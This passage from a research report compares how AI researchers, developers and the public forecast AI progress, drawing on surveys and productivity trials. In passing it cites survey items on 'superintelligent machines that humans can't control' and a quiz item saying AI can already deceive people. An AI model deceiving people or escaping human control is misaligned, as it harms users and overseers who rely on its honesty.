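| 200 AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| 101 robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| 548 non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |

The dates are medians. Respondents had no dated option later than 2100, so 2109 and 2118 are extrapolations and nobody should take them literally. (Only 473 of the non-experts are in the last column.)

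The non-experts were readers of an article on the news site The Conversation, not a sample of the public. The article was about a program that had just beaten top poker players. It also discussed a well-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take over, then invited readers to fill in the survey. Reading about an AI victory could easily lead someone to predict earlier dates, and people who care about AI are more likely to read such an article.

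Still, one article seems unlikely to explain a gap of 22 years. A year later, the US public gave even earlier dates, with a 50% chance by 2026, although the Centre's definition was at least as demanding as Walsh's. The two surveys combined people's answers in different ways, so the 13 years between 2026 and 2039 don't mean much. But if the article had badly inflated its readers' expectations, we would expect their dates to be earlier than the public's, not later.

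The groups disagreed much less about jobs than about when human-level machines would arrive. AI researchers thought 44% of the occupations were at risk within two decades and the readers thought 52% were, even though the researchers expected human-level machines to take twice as long. People who expected such machines sooner tended to consider more occupations at risk. But a researcher who thought human-level machines were 44 years off could still expect ordinary software and robots to threaten many jobs before then.

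### Why technical people gave later dates

One possible reason is that technical training teaches people how hard the problems are. A layperson who sees a program win at poker may conclude that machines can now reason under uncertainty. A researcher knows that the program can only play poker, and that getting a robot to fold laundry is a different project. Walsh takes this view and lists manipulation, common-sense reasoning and natural language as areas where AI was still weak.

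Alternatively, technical training may make people cautious about extreme probabilities. Someone who has studied statistics, or has seen many projects run late, might avoid answers like 95% whatever the question. They would seem sceptical whenever other people were confident that something would happen, even without any special knowledge of AI.

These explanations imply different forecasts. If AI is harder than lay people think, all of the researchers' dates should be later. If researchers are only more cautious, their dates should be more spread out, with a later date for a 90% chance but an earlier one for a 10% chance, since a cautious person doesn't rule out surprises. In Walsh's data, counting from 2017, the AI researchers' waits for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 18, 44 and 92 years, and the readers' were 9, 22 and 43. The researchers' waits were about twice as long at all three levels,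 which fits the first explanation well and leaves little of the difference to be explained by caution.

The graduates' answers in the 2018 survey don't fit either explanation well. Caution would explain why the gap was widest for 2068, when everyone else was most confident, but the most confident quarter of graduates gave 97% or more, almost the same as the most confident quarter of everyone else. If graduates merely expected slower progress, their probabilities should have kept climbing after 2038, but their mean rose by only 2 points over the next 30 years, while everyone else's rose by 10. The gap seems more likely to come from a minority of graduates who doubted that such machines would arrive within 50 years.

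Careless answers could produce the same pattern. People who click through a survey at random will give an average probability of about 50% for every date, and will sometimes claim a degree they don't have. About 30 such people among the 195 would lower the mean for 2068 by 5 points. The table also compares technical graduates with everyone else, including people who never went to college, so some of the gap may come from general education, sex, age or income instead of technical training. I'd put little weight on any explanation of the graduates' answers until someone has ruled out these possibilities.

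### AI researchers and the public since ChatGPT

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has collected forecasts since 2025, experts expected faster AI progress than the US public did. Walsh had found the opposite, so the difference between experts and the public seems to have reversed, although the panel used different experts and questions.

The reversal doesn't extend to every forecast about AI. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning that the systems could perceive and feel things from a point of view of their own. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, and the medians were close:

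| Probability that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Other respondents gave years for fixed probabilities. Researchers and the public both gave a median of 2030 for a 10% chance that AI would have subjective experience, and 2050 for a 50% chance. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer, they found no significant difference in timing between the groups. However, the public gave a significantly higher probability that AI would never have subjective experience, with a median of 25%, compared with 10% among researchers.

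These answers are also evidence against the idea that technical people generally avoid extreme probabilities. The researchers' median for 2024 was closer to zero than the public's, and their median for 2100 was further from 50%. They were less inclined to allow for "never", whereas the technical graduates of 2018 were more doubtful about the long run than other people.

However, a forecast about subjective experience is a poor guide to what someone expects AI to be able to do. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The researchers had no such majority for any task on the list. A researcher could therefore expect superhuman AI by 2034 and still think it very unlikely that the system would feel anything, while a member of the public who expected an AI judge might expect it to have feelings too. The two groups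 could agree on when AI will have subjective experience and still disagree widely about how fast AI will progress.

Since 2018, people closer to the technology have remained more willing to see it built. In the 2024 survey, 41% of the public but only 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. Before ChatGPT, the Centre for the Governance of AI put expectations about high-level machine intelligence on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). AI researchers averaged 0.08 and the public −0.17. Both averages are close to neutral, so researchers were less worried than the public but not clearly optimistic.

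### Developers' views of AI's ability

Software developers have answered many questions about AI since 2023, but mostly about the tools they use now. The largest source is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), about 30% of respondents said their AI tools were good or very good at complex tasks, and about 40% said they were bad or very poor. The most common complaint, from 66%, was that solutions are "almost right, but not quite".

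The survey separates people who are still learning to code from developers with different amounts of work experience, which gives a rough comparison by training:

| Group | AI is good at complex tasks | AI is bad at complex tasks | Trust AI's accuracy | Favour using AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 34% | 35% | 37% | 53% |
| 1–5 years' experience | 32% | 43% | 34% | 63% |
| 5–10 years' experience | 29% | 43% | 33% | 63% |
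| Over 10 years' experience | 27% | 40% | 31% | 60% |

More experienced developers rated AI's ability lower and trusted it less, though the differences are modest. We'd expect this if training helps people notice subtle mistakes. But experienced developers are also older and may give AI harder work, so the tools could have performed worse for them. Keenness to use AI, shown in the last column, doesn't follow the same pattern. People learning to code were the least keen even though they rated AI's ability highest, perhaps because they have the most to lose if it does the jobs they are training for.

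Developers also seem more distrustful than ordinary users. In the YouGov survey that asked about trust, 69% of AI users trusted AI at least somewhat, about twice the share of developers who trusted its accuracy in 2025. The questions were different, and about a fifth of the developers took neither side, so the true gap is probably smaller. Developers also have an unusually quick way to catch mistakes, since bad code often fails when they run it. (Their judgement of AI isn't infallible, and some have misjudged how much it speeds up their own work.)

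The 2025 ratings cover tools that are now well out of date. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62% had a favourable view of using AI tools at work, up from 60%. Among daily users, the share was 71%, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

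Stack Overflow also reports that trust in AI jumped from 31% of respondents in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. New answer options could explain most of the increase. Developers chose between degrees of trust and distrust in 2025, but four of the six options in 2026 began with "I trust it", followed by a condition such as "for low-risk work tasks only". A developer who distrusted AI in 2025 could have chosen that answer in 2026 without changing their mind. Only 7% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions, while 48% trusted it when they could easily check the output.

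None of these figures is a forecast, and the respondents aren't a random sample of developers. Our World in Data points out that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey, and developers who now take all their questions to a chatbot have less reason to visit the site.

### Job fears in technology work

In 2025, developers were not obviously more alarmed about their jobs than other workers. In Stack Overflow's survey that year, 15% saw AI as a threat to their job, 64% didn't and 21% were unsure. In the same year, 15% of US workers told Gallup that technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years (Fortune, 2026). The match is partly a coincidence, since Stack Overflow's respondents come from all over the world and "threat" could mean lower pay or duller work.

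Since then, workers in general have become more worried. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees, 18% expected to lose their job to AI or automation within five years, rising to 23% among those whose organisation had adopted AI (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). In response to a different question in September, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). There doesn't seem to be a comparable published figure for developers, so we can't tell whether they have become more worried too.

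In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis found that workers in Gallup's US panel were more afraid of displacement if generative AI could do more of their occupation's tasks. The gap between more and less exposed workers began to widen in early 2026. Programming is one of the more exposed occupations on measures of this kind. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were also more than twice as likely as occasional users to say that their job was very likely to disappear.

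This last result complicates the Annenberg finding that heavy users were not clearly more worried about their jobs. Gallup's panel is much larger, and Gallup asked how likely workers thought their jobs were to disappear, not how worried they were. Makridis also compares frequent users with occasional ones, not with people who never use AI. The gap was 6.7 points at its widest, and in most waves only 3% to 4% of all workers called the loss of their job very likely. A survey of 1,330 people could easily miss a difference that small, so frequent use at work probably goes with somewhat more fear of losing one's job.

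Fear of losing a technology job may also have little to do with AI progress. HRD's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* cites Gallup figures showing that technology workers make up 13% of laid-off adults but only 6% of employed ones. Yet 1% of all laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. A developer whose colleagues lost their jobs in a restructuring might expect to be laid off too without having any view on how capable AI will be in 2030.

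Surveys that cover only technology workers can't show whether they expect more from AI than other people do. The World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten developers expected their role to change further in 2026, but gives no comparable figure for nurses or accountants. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) describe a workforce in which AI has made one half more confident and excited, while the other half is unsure whether there is still a place for them. A newsletter about technology careers ran their survey, so the respondents may not be typical even of technology workers.

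### Missing forecasts from lay people with technical degrees

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to report AI timelines by technical degree, and none seems to include both developers' and the general public's answers to the same timeline question. The 2018 result, which predates ChatGPT, therefore remains the only direct evidence on how lay people with technical training differ from everyone else about the pace of AI.

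In 2018, technical graduates' forecasts were much closer to the public's than to the researchers', so the researchers' later shift toward expecting faster progress is weak evidence that the graduates shifted too. Technical graduates may now expect faster progress than the public, but the developer surveys provide little evidence either way because they mostly cover today's tools.

A new poll of about 2,000 adults could test this by repeating the 2018 questions and asking about degrees again. It would probably detect a gap of 7 points in either direction. Asking about current work too would separate bridge engineers from developers who work with AI agents all day. The Centre for the Governance of AI has made its 2018 data public, so anyone could check whether the original gap remains after adjusting for age, sex and general education, and whether it also appears among the 735 people with programming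 experience.

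## Age, education and self-rated knowledge

Almost every pollster records age and education, and many also ask people how much they know about AI. Few compare these traits with the dates people predict. In a 2024 Swedish study that did, respondents with more education or higher self-rated knowledge were more hopeful about AI but didn't expect it to advance any sooner.

### Six developments in Sweden

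*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of Swedish adults conducted between June and October 2024. Of the 4,046 people randomly selected and invited, 1,026 (25.4%) responded. People who care about AI may have been more willing to answer, so the respondents could be less typical of Sweden than random selection suggests.

The survey covered six developments, such as "a very large increase in unemployment". Respondents first said whether they expected AI to lead to each one. Those who said yes then chose a time frame, from less than 1 year to more than 20 years.

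| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans can't control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |
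| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |

Medical advances were the only development that most people expected. The high share of "never" answers for all types of jobs may partly reflect the question's wording. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating all occupations only by 2116.

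More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that can do every job. A person could consistently expect the first without the second, since a superintelligent system might still be bad at some jobs, such as plumbing. But some respondents may have used the superintelligence question to express worry rather than make a forecast.

### Optimists, ambivalents and sceptics

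Fors Connolly and colleagues then looked for groups of people with similar expectations. They used latent class analysis, which models a population as a mix of a few hidden groups and estimates each group's size and how likely its members are to say yes to each question. They included five of the six yes-or-no questions and left out the one about all types of jobs, which they considered neither good nor bad news.

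| Chance of expecting the development | Optimists (47% of people) | Ambivalents (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advances | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Harm to democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 11% | 65% | roughly 10% |

The last figure for sceptics is an estimate from the overall share. Three groups fit the data best by one standard measure, and four by another. The researchers chose three because the result was simpler and easier to interpret.

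Each respondent went into the group that best matched their answers. The probability that a person belongs to group $k$ is

$$P(k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{5} p_{jk}^{\,y_j}\,(1-p_{jk})^{1-y_j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the population, $p_{jk}$ is the chance that a member says yes to question $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. With the numbers above, someone who says no to all five questions has a nearly 90% chance of being a sceptic. Someone who expects medical advances and nothing else has a nearly 80% chance of being an optimist. A single answer about medicine can therefore move a person from one group to the other.

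The group names are also a poor guide to how much change people expect. On average, ambivalents expected about 3.2 of the five developments, though much of what they expected was bad. Optimists expected an average of 2.0 and sceptics 0.8.

High self-rated knowledge ("good" or "very good") multiplied the odds of being an optimist rather than a sceptic by 2.78, and higher education (at least some study after secondary school) multiplied them by 2.56. Both estimates come from a model that also included age and gender, so each compares people who are alike on the other traits.

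The odds here are the number of optimists for every sceptic, which was about 4 in the whole sample. If there were 3.5 optimists per sceptic among people with low self-rated knowledge, there would be 9.7 among people with high self-rated knowledge. Optimists would then make up 78% of the optimists and sceptics in the low-knowledge group and 91% in the high-knowledge group. That difference is substantial, but much smaller than a 2.78-fold increase in the share of optimists.

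Self-rated knowledge didn't clearly separate the ambivalents from the optimists, so people who felt well informed were mainly less likely to be sceptics, and probably expected more change overall. Higher education, however, multiplied the odds of being an optimist rather than an ambivalent by 1.69. More educated people were therefore less likely to be sceptics, who expected the least change, but also less likely to be ambivalents, who expected the most. On a rough calculation these two effects cancel out, so education makes almost no difference to the number of developments a person expects.

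### Who gave earlier dates

Education did not correlate significantly with any of the six timelines, and self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with only one. People who rated their knowledge higher gave later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence (correlation of 0.14). Fors Connolly and colleagues had predicted that more educated people would give earlier dates, and that knowledge would matter more for when people expect changes than for whether they expect them, but neither prediction held up. Older people gave earlier dates for superintelligence (−0.19) and for mass unemployment (−0.13).

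A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things don't rise or fall together. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, which is about 2% for a correlation of 0.14 and just under 4% for −0.19. If you picked two people with different levels of self-rated knowledge, the one who claimed to know more would give the later date for superintelligence about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

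Even that small link may be mostly due to age. Older Swedes rated their knowledge lower (a correlation of −0.31) and gave earlier dates. Adjusting for age, using the published correlations, cuts the 0.14 to about 0.09, which could easily be chance. The link between age and dates holds up better, at about −0.15 after adjusting for knowledge. The researchers tested 24 correlations between personal traits and dates, so about one should look significant by chance, but the age result remains significant after a strict correction for this.

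The question about all types of jobs comes closest to measuring how fast people expect AI to progress, because it doesn't also involve humans losing control. The dates respondents gave for it did not correlate significantly with education (0.08), self-rated knowledge (0.02) or age (−0.12).

### The people without a date

The correlations almost certainly leave out everyone who answered "never", although the paper doesn't state this directly and its methods section treats "never" as a valid answer about timing. The correlations appear under a heading about respondents who believe the developments will occur, and the reported significance levels fit only a group of that size. For example, the correlation of −0.12 between age and the date for all types of jobs was not significant. It would easily have been significant among all 938 people who answered the question, but it falls just short among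 the roughly 266 who gave a date.

The results for superintelligence therefore describe about 318 people, a third of the sample. This matters because a trait can affect whether people expect something as well as when. In a hypothetical survey, 20 of 100 graduates expect superintelligence, 15 of them within ten years, while 60 of 100 non-graduates expect it, 30 of them within ten years. Among those who gave dates, graduates seem to expect it sooner, since 75% of them chose the next ten years, compared with 50% of non-graduates. But in the full groups, only 15% of graduates expect it within ten years, compared with 30% of non-graduates.

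Something similar may be happening with education in the Swedish data. Ambivalents were about six times as likely as optimists to expect uncontrollable superintelligence, and more educated people were less likely to be ambivalents. More educated people were therefore probably less likely to expect superintelligence at all, even though those who did expect it gave about the same dates as everyone else. Fors Connolly and colleagues could check this with their existing data by treating "never" as the latest possible date and recalculating the correlations for the whole sample.

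### Age in the United States

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) divides respondents to Pew's February survey into four age groups. The question about society covered the next 20 years.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use a chatbot daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Impact on society: positive | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
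| Impact on society: equally positive and negative | 30% | 32% | 31% | 29% |
| Impact on society: negative | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Impact on society: not sure | 8% | 12% | 12% | 21% |

Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect harm. Heavy use doesn't seem to explain their pessimism, because people aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to use chatbots daily but were 9 points less negative. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% by June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Gallup also found that views of AI worsened this year, particularly among young adults.

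Age made almost no difference to views on the pace of AI. In every age group, between 61% and 65% said AI is advancing too quickly, though that question doesn't measure timelines.

Polls disagree about whether young people are more likely to expect job losses:

- In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 81% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, falling steadily to 57% of people born before 1946.
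- In Pew's June survey, the share was between 72% and 74% in every age group under 65, and 63% among people 65 and over.
- In a May poll, CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect cuts.

The age groups in each poll are much smaller than the full sample, and the polls recruited respondents in different ways, so differences of a few points between polls mean little. But all three found that most younger and most older people expect fewer jobs. Answers also depend on the subject of the question. YouGov (2026) found in February that younger adults were more likely than older ones to expect AI to help the economy, although in every age group more people expected harm than help.

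### How "not sure" answers distort comparisons

The answers in each group add up to 100%, so a group with fewer "not sure" answers has a larger share of other answers. It can then look both more hopeful and more fearful than another group, even if people who give an opinion have similar views in both groups. Pew's question about AI's impact "on you, personally" is a clear example.

| Expected impact on own life | 18–29 | 65+ |
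|---|---|---|
| Positive, share of everyone | 20% | 17% |
| Negative, share of everyone | 37% | 28% |
| Not sure, share of everyone | 12% | 29% |
| Positive, share of those with an opinion | 23% | 25% |
| Negative, share of those with an opinion | 43% | 41% |

Young adults were more likely than the oldest respondents to expect good effects, and also more likely to expect bad ones. Both gaps nearly disappeared among respondents who had an opinion.

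After the same adjustment, 52% of adults under 30 expect harm to society as a whole, compared with 44% in each of the three older groups. The unadjusted share declined steadily with age, but the adjusted figures show only a difference between people under 30 and everyone else.

Leaving out the "not sure" answers assumes that unsure people would split the same way as others their age. Marquette Law School (2026) offers a rough check. In its July poll, which allowed only two answers, 30% of people called AI a good thing for society and 70% a bad thing. In Pew's survey, the people who chose a side split 29% to 71%. So across the whole public, people who are undecided or in the middle may lean much the same way as everyone else, but neither poll shows whether this is true within each age group.

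The adjustment can also widen a gap. In Pew's data, 40% of lower-income adults and 33% of upper-income adults expected AI to harm society, but lower-income adults were more than twice as likely to be unsure (19% compared with 8%). Among those with an opinion, 49% of lower-income adults and 36% of upper-income adults expected harm, so the gap grows from 7 points to 13.

"Not sure" answers are most common among people who know least about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that half of those who had heard nothing about AI were unsure about its effect on society, compared with 8% of those who had heard a lot. Among people with an opinion, 51% of those who had heard nothing expected harm, compared with 43% of those who had heard a lot. When unsure respondents are included, the figures are 25% and 39%. Only 127 respondents had heard nothing, so the 51% figure could be off by well over 10 points.

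### Education in the United States

Quinnipiac's March poll is the best test of whether the Swedish results on education hold elsewhere. It compares adults with and without a four-year college degree. Differences of less than about 7 points could be due to chance.

| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 43% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 86% | 77% |
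| More good than harm in health care | 50% | 39% |
| More good than harm in daily life | 40% | 31% |
| More good than harm in education | 28% | 27% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 73% | 68% |
| AI is developing faster than expected | 53% | 50% |

Graduates were both more excited and more concerned than non-graduates. "Not sure" answers can't explain the difference this time, because no more than 3% of either group failed to answer those two questions.

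The largest gap in expected benefits was in health care. This fits the Swedish study, where expecting medical advances strongly separated optimists from sceptics. But graduates were no more hopeful about AI in education and, if anything, slightly more likely to expect job losses. Education seems to go more with expecting particular benefits from AI than with general optimism.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found no clear link between education and overall outlook on AI. In November 2025, 61% of people with a bachelor's degree trusted information from AI at least somewhat, compared with 41% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Yet similar shares of the two groups, 54% and 52%, thought AI would make society worse over the next 20 years.

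Graduates use AI more, and 66% of NORC's daily users expected AI to make society better, compared with 19% of people who never used it. (NORC's daily users were much more positive than Annenberg's heavy users, perhaps because NORC didn't offer an "equally positive and negative" answer.) But if education mattered only through use, we'd expect graduates to be only about 5 points less negative, because half of the least educated group used AI too and many graduates used it only occasionally. A survey of 1,090 people could easily miss a gap that small.

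Income shows a clearer pattern than education, and one that also appears in Sweden. IT-Branschen's *Swedes believe AI will make almost everything worse* reports a newer Swedish survey in which high earners more often saw opportunities in AI and expected their children to benefit, while low earners more often saw threats. Since education and income usually go together, some of the optimism among educated Swedes in 2024 may have come from having more money and less to fear from a changing job market. Fors Connolly and colleagues didn't include income in their model.

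College-educated adults are also somewhat more likely to expect advanced AI at all. In Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 survey, 80% of them thought someone would develop expert-level AI, compared with 72% of other adults. For superhuman AI, the shares were 70% and 65%. The other respondents were unsure or thought something would prevent it. That could mean a government ban as well as a technical dead end, so a person who answered "prevented" might still think the technology is possible.

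### Self-rated and tested knowledge

The Swedish finding on self-rated knowledge holds up fairly well in the United States. In the Quinnipiac poll, 40% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 22% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The gap remains when we leave out people with no opinion (43% against 27%).

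However, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be very excited (12% against 3%), yet they chose "not excited at all" more often than people who said they knew a good amount (36% against 24%). Feeling knowledgeable seems to go with strong opinions in both directions, so an average for this group would hide a lot of disagreement.

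Bryson Gillette measured both self-rated and tested knowledge, and the two related differently to people's expectations. The test covered whether AI could already do each of 16 things.

| | Expect expert-level AI | Expect superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated knowledge** | | |
| None | 65% | 57% |
| Basic | 76% | 70% |
| Working | 78% | 70% |
| Advanced or expert | 71% | 59% |
| **Test score** | | |
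| Low (0–7) | 59% | 54% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 74% | 66% |
| High (12–16) | 86% | 77% |

Expectations rose steadily with test scores, but fell among people who considered themselves advanced or expert. Very few people in this group were unsure, and a quarter thought that something would prevent expert-level AI, compared with 15% of people with a working knowledge. A poll that measured only self-rated knowledge would have made the most "knowledgeable" Americans seem more doubtful about advanced AI than people with a basic understanding.

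The test results probably exaggerate the effect of knowledge. For several questions, the correct answer was that AI can already do something impressive or alarming, such as deceive people. A respondent who thinks highly of AI would get these right without knowing much about it, and would also tend to expect expert-level AI. Questions about how AI systems work would separate knowledge from high expectations better than questions about what they can do.

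## How people infer AI's future from their own use

Surveys show that frequent chatbot users rate AI's ability higher than other people do, but they don't show how people go from using AI to forecasting its progress. Experiments can partly explain this. Someone tries a few tasks with a particular model, judges the answers, and guesses how AI would do on tasks they haven't tried. They then compare this impression of AI's ability with the one they had a year or two ago and extend the change into the future.

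A mistake at any step carries through to the forecast and can make it too high or too low. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately and with different people, so we don't know which mistakes matter most.

### The tasks people try

Most people see AI do a narrow range of things. Practical advice made up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests in OpenAI data covered by Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and coding help only 4.6%. Among US adults, the most common use of chatbots is basic information search, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). A chatbot could already write a decent email in 2024, so someone who only wants emails has had little chance to notice progress since then. (The 4.6% is a share of requests, not of people, and many programmers now use separate coding tools.)

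People are also poor judges of which tasks they use AI for. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares how often people said they would use AI for a task with how often they did. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of participants did. More than 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. The gap between predicted and actual use was significant for 8 of 12 easy tasks, but only 3 of 12 difficult ones. If people forget these small uses, their impression of AI may rest on a few memorable successes and failures.

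### The model behind the answers

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, argued that two groups of people talk past each other because they have used different technology. According to the technology news site The Decoder, one group judges AI by outdated models, while the other uses the latest models in coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for professional programming, maths and research. The best models then included GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6.

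Karpathy thinks how much AI progress people see depends on what they use AI for, as well as which model they use. A computer can check whether code passes its tests, which makes it easier to train models to write code than to give good advice, and AI companies also earn more from coding. So a person who pays for the best model and asks it only for recipes would still miss most of the recent progress.

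Users can't always tell which model they are using. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, much older and weaker than people might assume. By November, voice mode had newer models called GPT Live, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), and 250 million people a week were using it, some only for dictation. But people who tried it in the spring and gave up still remember the old model.

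Few people pay for AI. In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about 6%. By December, it had more than 100 million among about 1.2 billion, or about 8% (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Only the later subscriber count includes business subscriptions, so the number of paying consumers grew by less than these counts suggest. CPTV's *A handful of American households pay for AI* reports that just 3% of all US households, including those that don't use AI, pay for it for personal use.

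Whether someone pays for AI is only a rough guide to what they have seen it do. Many subscribers never open a coding agent, and many employees use one their company pays for. The gap between free and paid models may also shrink. Willison (2026) quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thinks OpenAI is introducing advertising partly so it can afford to give its best models to people who don't pay.

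Models differ enough to leave their users with different impressions of AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of them correctly on a single try, while the smaller and faster GPT-6 Luna answered 74.8%. Someone who had only used Luna would see more than ten times as many failures on such questions as someone who had only used Astra.

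A survey by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also gives some support to Karpathy's argument. Among the 349 technical workers surveyed between February and April, those who used the coding agents Claude Code or Codex reported that AI added more to the value of their work than other respondents reported. But these are people's own estimates, and workers who already expected a lot from AI may have been quicker to adopt the agents.

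### Judging the results

Even experienced professionals can be wrong about whether AI helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known evidence, a METR trial of 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

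The table converts the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

AI slowed the developers down by 19%, yet after finishing the study they still believed it had sped them up by 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it is weak evidence about beginners or small new projects. The gap between belief and measurement is more relevant to forecasts. A developer does each task once, with AI or without it, so never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

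AI may seem faster than it is because it makes work feel easier. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, studied 1,237 US adults and 24 short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or editing a text. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On average, the predictions were accurate for people working alone, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no significant time on the easy ones. Participants who used AI still reported less mental effort.

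The largest mismatch was on a logic puzzle. People expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer, because GPT-4o gave long answers that were hard to follow. People who used AI more often were no better or worse at predicting the time it saves. The people who made predictions didn't do the tasks, so the study can't show whether they would have corrected their predictions after trying.

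METR had a different problem when it tried to repeat its trial with newer tools. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, February 2026).

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

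METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is larger than it measured.

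The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. But the follow-up doesn't overturn the finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them, because METR didn't report a new comparison of believed and measured gains. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates that AI sped up tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% where developers had expected it to save substantial time. Developers may be able to tell which tasks suit AI while still overestimating how much it helps. Both estimates are subject to the problems with METR's data.

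Some errors are also hard to see. In 40% of the cases where a model failed one of Kelly and colleagues' questions, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A user who asks how many chairs are in a photo and gets 13 instead of 14 will rarely count them again. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in only 7% of their failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's. (An AI model did this labelling, so the figures are approximate.)

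In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than people normally do, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. If the same is true outside the laboratory, people who know more about AI could overestimate how much it has helped them.

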